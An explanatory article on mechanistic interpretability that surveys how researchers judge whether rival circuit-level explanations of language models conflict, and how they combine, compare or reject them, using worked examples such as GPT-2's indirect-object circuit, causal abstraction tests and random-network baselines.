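# When to combine and when to reject conflicting mechanistic explanations of an AI model

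## What a mechanistic explanation says, and how two can disagree

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks, the systems behind most current AI, turn inputs into outputs. Researchers examine the inside of a trained network and look for an algorithm that a person can follow. They hope to produce a mechanistic explanation, an account of some behavior of the network that names an algorithm and identifies the internal parts that carry it out. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, trace this strategy to the life sciences, where researchers explain an organism by finding its working parts and establishing how they are organized.

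Unlike biologists, researchers who study neural networks can measure and change every number inside their subject exactly, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). But this access does not settle which simplified account of a network is right, and two teams can study the same network carefully and still publish explanations that contradict each other. Anyone relying on them, perhaps to judge whether a model is safe to release, then has to decide what to do with both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks that interpretability brings to AI safety.

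### Inside a network

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Training sets its weights, which are numbers that stay the same for every input. Running the network on an input produces more numbers at every step, called activations.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds its result to it, so researchers can separate what each component contributed.

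Two kinds of component add to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens so far and uses them to copy over a mixture of what the residual stream holds at those positions. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer applies a nonlinear function to the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the numbers at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

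A feature is something about the input that the model represents internally, such as the fact that a word is a person's name. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for features as directions in the space of activations, meaning particular mixtures of many neurons. Barez and colleagues caution that even if a direction steers a model toward or away from refusing requests, the model may also represent refusal in other ways.

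A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to its discoverers, produces a given behavior. Its nodes can be whole heads and MLP layers, or features.

Observing activations shows what information is present but not whether the network uses it, so researchers intervene. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy a component's activation from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. Researchers use both techniques to measure faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the network does. The choice of replacement value can affect the result. Zero is arbitrary, and later components may depend on a head's average output as if it were a constant, so setting that output to zero can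 disrupt computations unrelated to the behavior being studied.

### A sentence and its circuit

Much of the field has practiced on one small task, called indirect object identification. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent reader continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, does this. On 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, by an average margin of 3.56 logits.

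The proposed algorithm has three steps: find all the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Three main groups of attention heads carry it out.

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and register that the name has already appeared.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass this on to the end of the sentence, where it lowers the attention that the next group gives to "John".
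- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Four supporting groups bring the circuit to 26 attention heads. Wang and colleagues claim that these heads, connected in this way, account for most of the model's performance on the task. To test this, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, and the model kept 87% of its margin. The model cannot do the task when all the MLP layers after the first are removed, but the test left every MLP intact. The circuit therefore explains only the attention heads' contribution.

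### When an algorithm matches a network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides a mechanistic explanation into the *what* and the *where*. In the Mary and John example, the what is the three-step algorithm and the where is the set of heads. Some researchers, including Wang and colleagues, find the where first by isolating a circuit, then interpret it to find the what. Others start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for places that could hold its variables.

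A mechanistic explanation has to match more than the model's outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioral faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same answers, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps match too. Many algorithms would answer "Mary" as GPT-2 does, but most of them would reach that answer through different steps.

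Causal abstraction makes the stronger requirement exact. Let *h* be the network's activations at one stage, *f* the network's computation from that stage to the next, and *g* the corresponding step of the algorithm. Let τ be a mapping that translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The two fit when

τ(*f*(*h*)) = *g*(τ(*h*)).

On the left, the network computes a result, which is then translated, while on the right, the translation comes first and the algorithm computes the result. If both routes always give the same value, mathematicians say the diagram "commutes". Causal abstraction also requires the routes to agree under interventions. Changing something inside the network and then translating must give the same result as making the matching change in the algorithm and running it.

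Researchers test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input (the base) but set one group of activations to the values it takes on another input (the source). They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs agree.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The task is logical AND, which outputs True only if both inputs are True. The candidate algorithm has two internal variables, one for each input. The network has two hidden neurons and outputs True when their sum exceeds 1.

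| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, False | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
| False, True | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | False |
| True, False | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | False |
| True, True | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | True |

The network is right on all four inputs. To test whether neuron 1 holds the first variable and neuron 2 the second, we can take (False, True) as the base and (True, False) as the source, and replace the base's value for the first variable with the source's. Both variables in the algorithm are then True, and it outputs True. The network has 0.45 from the source and 0.50 from the base, which sum to 0.95, and it outputs False. No ordinary input produces that pair of values, so testing on ordinary inputs would not have exposed the mismatch.

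Each of the 16 ordered pairs of inputs allows two swaps, one per variable, for 32 in total. The network and the algorithm disagree on six, so the accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%. One further training step, aimed at this mismatch, raised the accuracy to 100% without changing the network's answer to any input when nothing is swapped. Under this mapping, the algorithm correctly describes the network only after that step.

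A low score can also result from a wrong mapping. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar AND network that fails the swap test when the experimenters swap individual neurons, but passes it perfectly when they first rotate the coordinates by 20 degrees. The rotation works because each variable lies along a direction that mixes the two neurons.

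Explanations of large models almost never reach 100% interchange intervention accuracy. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), work on these models aims for approximate causal abstraction, and Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats interchange intervention accuracy as a graded measure of faithfulness. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of behavioral variance, which leaves considerable room for a second explanation.

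### Four ways to differ

Two explanations may describe different algorithms. One researcher might hold that the S-inhibition heads transmit the name "John", so that the name movers attend less to that word, while another holds that they transmit the position of the first "John", so that the name movers attend less to that position. The two accounts make the same predictions on ordinary sentences. Wang and colleagues tested them on altered sentences in which the name and position signals conflicted, and found that both signals matter, position more than name.

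Two explanations may also describe the same algorithm but place it in different parts of the model. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads at once, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They selected the eight strongest as "backup" name movers. A team that started from the ablated model would have reported a different set of heads for the same step.

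A third difference is level of detail. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examines GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task through sparse features, which are activation patterns that are mostly inactive at any given time, while Wang and colleagues worked with whole attention heads. Descriptions at two levels can both be right, but readers can easily infer too much from the coarser one. In a second experiment from their 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues found a part of a language model that matched, with 100% accuracy, a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". The coarse algorithm correctly predicted the result of every swap, but closer inspection showed that this part held the identities of the two words side by side, so it would have been wrong to conclude that the model stores the entailment relation itself.

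Finally, explanations can cover different inputs. Wang and colleagues built their circuit from 15 sentence templates in which only the subject's name repeats. They then added a sentence about Mary, "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that both names repeat. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, and the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". An explanation of the model's behavior on these new inputs goes beyond the original circuit without contradicting it.

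Only some of these differences are conflicts. For Méloux and colleagues, two explanations conflict when they share an explanatory goal and a simplification strategy but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Differences in detail or coverage do not meet that definition, but they can easily hide a conflict that does.

### Four verdicts

Three ideas from the philosophy of science are relevant when explanations conflict. An idealization is a deliberate falsehood or omission that keeps an explanation simple, such as leaving the MLP layers out of the Mary-and-John circuit. Explanatory pluralism is the view that one system may need several explanations that do not reduce to one. Robustness analysis means checking which conclusions hold when the models, methods or assumptions change.

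Faced with two explanations that seem to disagree, a researcher can reach one of four verdicts:

- Combine them, if each is right about part of the mechanism and one account can hold both parts. The name signal and the position signal belong together in this way.
- Keep them side by side, if they answer different questions or simplify in different ways, and merging them would cost each its use. A description in terms of heads and one in terms of features may be such a pair.
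- Reject one (or both), if an experiment goes against it. The 5% drop rules out the idea that only the three name movers are able to copy the name.
- Withhold judgment, if the two really conflict and the available tests cannot tell them apart.

Researchers disagree about how long they must withhold judgment when explanations conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a model has a single underlying explanation. If they are right, there is a correct answer for better tests to find. Méloux and colleagues found many conflicting explanations that passed every test in networks small enough to search exhaustively, and they leave open whether a unique explanation is achievable.

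## Checking whether two explanations really disagree

Two explanations of the same network can look incompatible because the researchers studied different things, or because they simplified the same thing in different ways. To check for this, a researcher can compare, in order, the behavior and contrast that each explanation covers, the inputs, the level of description, and the simplifications. The easiest checks come first. Comparing contrasts often takes only a careful reading of two methods sections, while comparing simplifications usually takes new experiments.

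### The same behavior and the same contrast

Any event has several causes, and an explanation includes the ones that bear on a particular question. In *Idealization and Many Aims*, the philosopher of science Potochnik gives the example of a can of hairspray in a closed car on a hot day. The pressure in the can rises. The ideal gas law explains why heating the sealed can raises its pressure. The greenhouse effect explains why the can got hot, since sunlight passes through the car windows more easily than the infrared light that the warm seats give off. These two explanations of the rise in pressure are compatible because they answer different questions.

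With language models the question is harder to see, because it sits inside the metric. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a common measure of a circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*G*) − *m*(∅)).

Here *C* is the circuit, *G* is the full model, and ∅ is a baseline with an empty circuit. The quantity *m* is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of one chosen wrong answer. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1, and one that does no better than the baseline scores 0.

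In the Mary-and-John task, *m* is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose an attention head adds 2 to both logits. This leaves *m* unchanged, so a researcher who measures *m* will find that the head has no effect. But the head makes both names more likely relative to every other word, such as "the" or "them", so a researcher who measures the probability of "Mary" will find that it matters. Their circuits can differ without either being wrong, because the first explains why the model chose "Mary" rather than "John" and the second explains why it chose "Mary" rather than any other word.

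Activation patching adds a second contrast, which depends on the choice of the other input. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that runs experiments on a model's components and describes what each one does. They tell the agent that a patch with no effect can mean either that the component has no influence on the answer or that it holds the same relevant information on both inputs.

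An attention head that registers the request for a capital city would do the same thing on "The capital city of Italy is" and "The capital city of Germany is", so patching it from one run into the other would change nothing. Patching it from "The official language of Germany is" might change a lot. Two teams could each run one of these experiments correctly and report opposite conclusions about the head. To address this, Haklay and colleagues have their agent try several counterfactual inputs, each changing a different kind of information in the original.

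Labels for attention heads can mislead in a similar way. A head's query and key matrices determine where it attends, and its value and output matrices determine what it writes to the residual stream. For example, "previous-token head" describes where a head attends and "copies names" describes what it writes, so both labels could be true of the same head.

### The same inputs

Researchers usually look for a circuit by assembling a dataset of examples of one task. For each example, they estimate how much each edge (a connection in the model) matters to the output. They average these scores over the dataset and keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, generally 80% or more. Rai and colleagues point out that averaging treats every example as an instance of the same computation. If the model handles some examples differently from others, the procedure still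 returns a single circuit.

To see what such a circuit looks like, they mixed tasks. One was addition, with prompts like "10 + 50 =". Another was entity binding, in which the model has to recall which object is in which box. A prompt might say that a key is in box D and a rose is in box C, then stop just before naming what box D holds. They searched for circuits in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using addition alone, entity binding alone, and an even mixture of the two. Each circuit contained the top 5% of the model's edges.

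| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits each fail on the other's task, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit specialized for it. It is mostly the two specialized circuits combined: 28% of its edges appear in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A researcher who saw only its high scores would have no reason to suspect a mixture.

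A single task can also contain several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks, changing the complexity (two names or three), the syntax (active or passive) or the subject matter (names or single letters). They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. They counted a failure only when the circuit performed worse than the related variant's own circuit by more than the measurement noise. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one did, and in 7, neither did.

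The 7 double failures are the best evidence of separate mechanisms within one task. The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret, because one mechanism may contain the other or the two may only overlap. In Llama, a circuit for sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but not the reverse. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the score of a circuit for questions about the first object in a list fell from 0.93 on those questions to 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

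Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples before looking for circuits, a method they call data-driven circuit discovery. They record which edges matter most for each example, cluster examples with similar profiles, and then use the usual search to find one circuit per group. When they mixed whole tasks, every group contained examples of only one task. For the 7 pairs with double failures, the method put the two variants into different groups, and in 4 of them the resulting circuits clearly specialized in one variant or the other. For the other 129 pairs, it was not consistently better than splitting the examples at random. The method can therefore give researchers reason to suspect that the model uses two mechanisms on a dataset, but they would still have to confirm it.

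Someone who already has two competing explanations can run a simpler check by testing each team's circuit on the other team's dataset. If each circuit works only on its own team's inputs, the teams have probably described two mechanisms, and both can be right. If both circuits work on both datasets, the inputs don't explain the disagreement. The circuits can still differ considerably in this case. Among pairs that transferred both ways, the median pair shared only 54% of the edges that appeared in either circuit.

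The same check applies to claims about a single component. Earlier researchers had studied the Mary-and-John task in Pythia-160M, a small open model, and labeled attention head 2.6 a previous-token head. Haklay and colleagues built an agent that did not consistently find this pattern. They then ran the model on 150 texts from the Pile, a large and varied text collection, and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them.

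This figure counts only the token that receives the most attention, so it may understate how much attention the previous token gets. It is evidence against the label as a general description of what the head does, but it does not show that the label was wrong for the sentences the earlier researchers used. "Attends to the previous token in these sentences" and "usually attends elsewhere in ordinary text" are compatible, and they seem contradictory only if we leave out the qualifiers.

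### The same level

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) draws on a long discussion of levels among philosophers of biology. One neuroscientist may treat a neuron's firing as a simple step in a larger mechanism. Another may explain the firing by describing channels in the neuron's membrane that open and close. The second mechanism is inside a component of the first. Neither description is more mechanistic than the other, and the smaller parts are no more real than the larger ones.

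Neural networks can have nested mechanisms too. The explanation "the name mover heads copy the remaining name" treats copying as a simple step. An account of how the matrices inside a name mover head do the copying describes the same step in more detail.

Williams and colleagues use this picture to criticize the search for a single true decomposition of a network. Interpretability researchers often write about finding the "true" features or carving a network at its joints. One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The experimenter's choices affect how many features it finds and how fine-grained they are. One feature for names in a small dictionary might become separate features for first names and surnames in a larger one. Researchers call this feature splitting, and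 they have no principled way to say which dictionary is right.

Williams and colleagues think it is unwarranted to assume that there is only one true decomposition, which would mean that at least one of the two dictionaries is wrong. They think a good decomposition helps people understand, predict and change what the model does, and that the best one depends on the purpose. Controlling a model's outputs might call for a different set of parts than detecting deception.

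Their argument works best where the levels nest. If the features "first names" and "surnames" in one dictionary together make up "names" in the other, the two dictionaries agree. But two dictionaries of similar size can also fail to nest, with no combination of features from one giving a feature of the other. The analogy with neurons and membrane channels does not cover this case. Even someone who holds, like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, that a network has one underlying explanation can accept many nested descriptions of it, so the dispute is over decompositions that do not nest.

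Before attributing a disagreement to different levels of detail, a researcher should show how the coarse account follows from the fine one. Causal abstraction requires a translation from the fine variables to the coarse ones under which corresponding interventions in the two accounts give matching results. If no such translation exists, the two accounts may conflict even though one has more detail.

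For coarse accounts that group several heads together, Haklay and colleagues offer a more direct measurement. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output nearly unchanged. In GPT-2 small, exchanging one name mover with another usually did less damage than exchanging it with a head from a different group. They scored each grouping from −1 to 1, with a positive score meaning that heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. The published groups for the Mary-and-John circuit scored 0.21, while random groups averaged −0.28. On a task about colored objects in GPT-2 medium, the published groups scored only 0.02. By this measure, treating a group of heads as a single part is a rough approximation in the first circuit and has little support in the second.

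Some apparent differences of level arise because "feature" is used in two senses. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the part of the system that carries the information, from its content, what the information is about. Williams and colleagues note that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both. Someone who reports that a model has a feature for positive sentiment may be talking about content, while someone who reports that no neuron encodes positive sentiment is talking about vehicles. Both are right if the model represents sentiment along a direction that mixes many neurons.

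Two explanations at the same level may also be the same explanation in different words. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a criterion for this. A network is an implementation of an interpretation if the interpretation correctly describes it, and two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. In practice, the paper uses approximate equivalence, where the two sets of implementations are close together.

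Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence by comparing models.

1. Take a first model and make a variant of it by changing components outside its circuit. The variant should still have the same interpretation.
2. Compare the first model's internal activations with those of its variant and those of a second model. Record whether the variant is closer. Two sets of activations are close if a linear transformation can turn each into a good approximation of the other.
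3. Do the same starting from the second model, and repeat the whole procedure many times.

A model's own variant should be closer about half the time if the two models share an interpretation, and almost every time if they don't. With *n* repetitions there are 2*n* comparisons. If the variant is closer in *s* of them, the score is 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|, which is 1 when the variant is closer half the time (*s* = *n*) and 0 when it always is (*s* = 2*n*).

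Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, built a transformer for each, and made 100 variants of each transformer. Four of the algorithms sort the list and check the result, and the other two count. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The 0.43 makes sense because the four sorting algorithms are the same at a coarse level ("sort, then check") but differ in detail.

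They then compared models on the Mary-and-John task. Average scores were 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between families. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. A few pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why. When two papers conflict, it is worth checking that both are about the same model, because a circuit from Pythia is poor evidence against a circuit from GPT-2, even when the task is identical.

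The criterion works only at a fixed level of description. Sun and Toneva tried to define equivalence without fixing the level, and the definition failed. Coarse interpretations also fit a wider range of networks, so similar activations are weaker evidence that two coarse interpretations are equivalent.

### The same simplifications

Explanations at the same level can still idealize differently. Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* sorts idealizations by their purpose, and Potochnik summarizes the three kinds in *The Diverse Aims of Science*. Galilean idealizations make a calculation manageable, and scientists mean to remove them when they can. Minimalist idealizations leave out all but the most important causes. Multiple-models idealization uses several distinct models that together help scientists understand the same thing.

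Interpretability research contains all three kinds of idealization. A circuit with 5% of a model's edges is a minimalist idealization. Describing the same model using attention heads in one study and sparse features in another is multiple-models idealization, at least when the researchers treat the two descriptions as complementary.

Linear approximation is a clear Galilean case. Measuring an edge's effect exactly means ablating it and running the model again, which is slow for Llama-3.1-8B because it has about a million edges. A faster method, edge attribution patching, takes the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to the edge's signal, and multiplies it by the change in the signal. This is accurate if the output changes at a constant rate, but it can fail badly otherwise. Suppose the output rises by the same amount as the signal until the signal reaches 1, and then stays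 flat. If the signal is 3 on the original input and 0 on the other, replacing the 3 with 0 lowers the output by 1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is 0 × 3 = 0, and the edge looks irrelevant. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the slope over the whole path from 0 to 3. The average is 1/3, so the estimate is 1/3 × 3 = 1, which is correct. Two teams using these methods would disagree about whether the edge belongs in the circuit.

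Circuit tracing, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, combines several simplifications. The researchers build a replacement model in which more readable components imitate the MLP layers. The imitation is imperfect, so they add error terms for each prompt to make up the difference. They also freeze every head's attention weights at their values on the original prompt. Freezing makes it much easier to trace how information flows between tokens, but the method then can't explain why the heads attended where they did.

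Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that people who build a replacement model, a simplified stand-in for the original, supply many of its concepts themselves and can then mistake those concepts for the original's own. Two teams with different replacement models might therefore argue about the original model when they really disagree about how to build a replacement.

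| Simplification | What it can hide | How to relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear approximation | Effects that the slope at one point misses | Patch the disputed edges directly |
| Frozen attention patterns | Why heads attend where they do | Let the model recompute attention after each intervention |
| Replacement model with error terms | Whatever the imitation gets wrong | Train a closer imitation, or intervene on the original model |
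| Small circuit | Weak contributions from many components | Add edges and see whether the algorithm still fits |

Potochnik argues that researchers should keep many idealizations even when they could remove them. The world is causally complex and human understanding depends on simple patterns, so a false assumption that leaves out distracting causes can be worth keeping permanently. For example, scientists still use the ideal gas law, which ignores the size of molecules and the forces between them, although a more accurate equation has long been available.

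According to Potochnik, how much falsehood is acceptable depends on the purpose. Biologists often assume that a population is infinite, which lets them ignore genetic drift, the random changes in how common a gene is. This assumption is useful for studying natural selection but not for studying drift. A biologist studying selection and one studying drift may therefore use models that contradict each other about the size of the population, but the biologists don't disagree, because neither believes that the population is infinite. Similarly, freezing attention is acceptable for studying what a name mover head copies from "Mary", but not for studying why the head attends to "Mary".

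Potochnik also claims that scientists do little to check their idealizations. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, reply that this is true only if checking means returning to a complete, fully accurate description, which nobody has. Scientists do partly check their idealizations. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom ignored relativity. A few years later, Arnold Sommerfeld added relativistic effects and obtained slightly different energy levels, which accounted for fine details of hydrogen's spectrum that Bohr's model had missed. At low speeds the new model gave the same results as the old one. This showed that Bohr's main results did not depend on ignoring relativity, even though Sommerfeld's model still contained other idealizations, such as a proton with no internal structure.

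Luo and Chua connect this practice to the philosopher John Earman's rule that an effect is not genuine if it disappears when scientists remove the idealizations. Together, the rule and the piecemeal method give a test for disagreements between explanations.

1. List the simplifications behind each explanation, and mark the ones that they do not share.
2. Relax one of these, leave everything else as it was, and repeat the analysis.
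3. See whether the two explanations still disagree. If they do, restore the simplification and relax the next one.

Suppose one team freezes attention while studying the Mary-and-John task and reports that the S-inhibition heads contribute almost nothing, whereas Wang and colleagues gave them a central role. These heads work by changing where the name movers attend, which they cannot do when attention is frozen. If the team lets the model recompute attention after each ablation, the heads' contribution should reappear and the disagreement should vanish. By Earman's rule, the team then has to withdraw its claim that the heads are unimportant, but it can keep its account of how the name movers copy a name once they attend to it.

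A finding becomes more credible if it still holds when an assumption behind it is relaxed. Rai and colleagues computed the faithfulness scores for addition and entity binding with integrated gradients, an approximation. They repeated the mixing experiments with the simpler gradient method and with direct patching, and again found that mixed circuits stayed faithful to both tasks, so the linear approximation does not explain the result.

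The test has trouble with simplifications that depend on each other. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes the standard view, on which each idealization is harmless because removing it would make little difference, and contrasts it with the view that some models are distorted throughout. Replacement models can be like this, because removing the replacement components altogether also removes the features in the explanation and leaves nothing to compare. A researcher can still relax the simplification partially, by training closer imitations with smaller error terms and checking whether the two explanations become more alike. Two simplifications may also produce a disagreement jointly, so that relaxing either one alone changes nothing. If a disagreement remains after each simplification has been relaxed on its own, it is worth relaxing the most suspicious ones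 in pairs.

### What makes two explanations rivals

One objection to these checks is that, with enough ingenuity, someone can redescribe any conflict as a difference of question, level or idealization, so that no explanation could count against another.

This worry has a mathematical version. An explanation needs a mapping from the network's states to the algorithm's variables, and Sun and Toneva consider what happens when any mapping is allowed, however complicated. If an interpretation specifies only which outputs go with which inputs, every circuit that produces those outputs implements it. Sun and Toneva cite a proof that, under mild assumptions, the same is true of richer interpretations. Without limits on the mapping, every explanation fits, so none of them conveys anything about how the network works.

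Before comparing two explanations, researchers should agree on the network, inputs and contrast they are discussing, and on which kinds of mapping they will accept. Each explanation must then rule something out. It conflicts with another explanation only if it rules out part of the other's account of what the network computes or where.

Many published claims are too weak to meet this condition. "These three heads copy the name" is compatible with "those eight heads can copy the name too", but "only these three heads can copy the name" contradicts the claim about the eight heads. Similarly, "the S-inhibition heads transmit only the name" and "they transmit only the position" cannot both be true, and Wang and colleagues refuted both when they found that both signals matter. A defender of such a claim can drop the word "only" and keep the rest, which may well be right, but should say that the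 claim has changed.

Some explanations differ only in notation. When Méloux and colleagues counted explanations of small networks, they did not count one as new if it only swapped the labels 0 and 1. They also mention a harder case, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in terms of different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence could or should decide between such theories. The problem arises less often for neural networks than this comparison suggests, because two explanations that predict the same outputs may still predict different effects from an intervention inside the network, which researchers can carry out.

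Méloux and colleagues write an explanation as a pair (*S*, τ), where *S* is the circuit and τ maps its states to the algorithm's variables. By their definition, two explanations conflict if they share an explanatory goal and a simplification strategy but posit different pairs. We can check whether the goal is the same by comparing behavior, contrast and inputs, and whether the simplification strategy is the same by comparing levels and idealizations.

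XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network could compute it by checking that at least one input is true and that not both are. It could also check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. These algorithms have different intermediate steps, so an explanation that posits one conflicts with an explanation that posits the other if both describe the same network, simplified in the same way. Two explanations that posit the same algorithm also conflict if they place its intermediate steps in different neurons. Under the definition, explanations can conflict even if no available test can tell them apart. In one small XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found that both matched the network perfectly, each in more than one place.

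## Testing rival explanations and rejecting the ones that fail

Once we know that two explanations conflict, the next step is to try to eliminate one. The tests below start with the most basic ones, which take the least effort. Each test can count against an explanation, but none can show that one is right, and both explanations may fail the same test.

### Comparing with a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar problem in AI research, where many methods produce plausible explanations even of untrained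 networks with random weights.

The paper proposes a test. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to *B* copies with random weights, and score every result in the same way. If *k* of the random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

A small *p* means that random networks rarely do as well. With 20 copies, the lowest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

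One of the paper's experiments uses probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to predict a property from a model's activations. The probes had to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an early Google language model. Probes on every layer did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies of BERT. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a probe can still detect words like "awful".

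This result removes evidence for the explanation but does not show that it is false. BERT may well compute sentiment, but a successful probe is not evidence that it does. If one of two rival explanations depends on such a probe, it loses that support, but this does not make the other explanation more credible.

What a researcher learns also depends on how they randomize the network. In Pythia-160M, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Using only the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, the probes accounted for about 45% of the variation. When the experimenters kept the embeddings and randomized everything after them, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. Probes did better on the trained layers than on the random ones, and the gap was clear by the end of the network. The model's layers therefore contribute to its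 knowledge of geography, but much of what the probes found was already in the embeddings.

A circuit can be tested with less compute by comparing it with a random set of components from the same trained network. Removing any large set of components is likely to hurt a model, so damage alone is weak evidence that a circuit matters. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. They set each circuit's activations to zero, then did the same to a random set of equal size with the same mix of attention heads and MLP blocks. For most tasks, zeroing the circuit did clearly more damage. For a Boolean logic task, the damage was similar for both sets, even though the same components kept appearing in the circuits for individual examples. Consistent appearance in circuits is therefore not always good evidence that a task depends on a component.

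### Checking what the components carry

A group of neurons can pass the random comparison and still carry no information about the question. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small Alibaba model, ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons with large effects on the margin (the correct letter's logit minus the wrong letter's), then replaced their values in several ways.

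| Neurons | Replacement value | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| 12 selected | Zero | −27% |
| 12 random | Zero | 0% |
| 12 selected | Value from another question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| 12 selected | Value from another question with the other correct letter | +1% |
| 12 selected | Average over other questions | 0% |

The first two rows look like strong evidence that the selected neurons help answer the question. Zeroing the same neurons also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

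Giving the neurons their values from a question with a different answer did not push the model toward the wrong option, as it should have if they encoded the answer, either as Paris or as option A. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question. Their typical magnitude was 2.53, and they typically differed from their average by only 0.12, so zeroing a neuron changed it about 20 times as much as a swap did. Later layers apparently depend on this near-constant signal, which zeroing removes, but because the signal barely changes between questions, it cannot indicate which city is correct.

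The experiment refutes the claim that these neurons carry the answer, but the model may still depend on them. Yavuz changed activations only at the last token of the prompt, so the same neurons could still carry information about the question at earlier positions.

A second experiment, which gave a more mixed result, followed a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire had changed a larger model's answer to a *Lion King* riddle from "Scar" to "Simba" by removing 18 neurons. Yavuz asked three small models questions like "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model first has to reach the intermediate answer, that the main character is Simba. Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from a run on "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into the run on the full question. Across the three models, swaps like this made the model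 prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while swapping random neurons never did.

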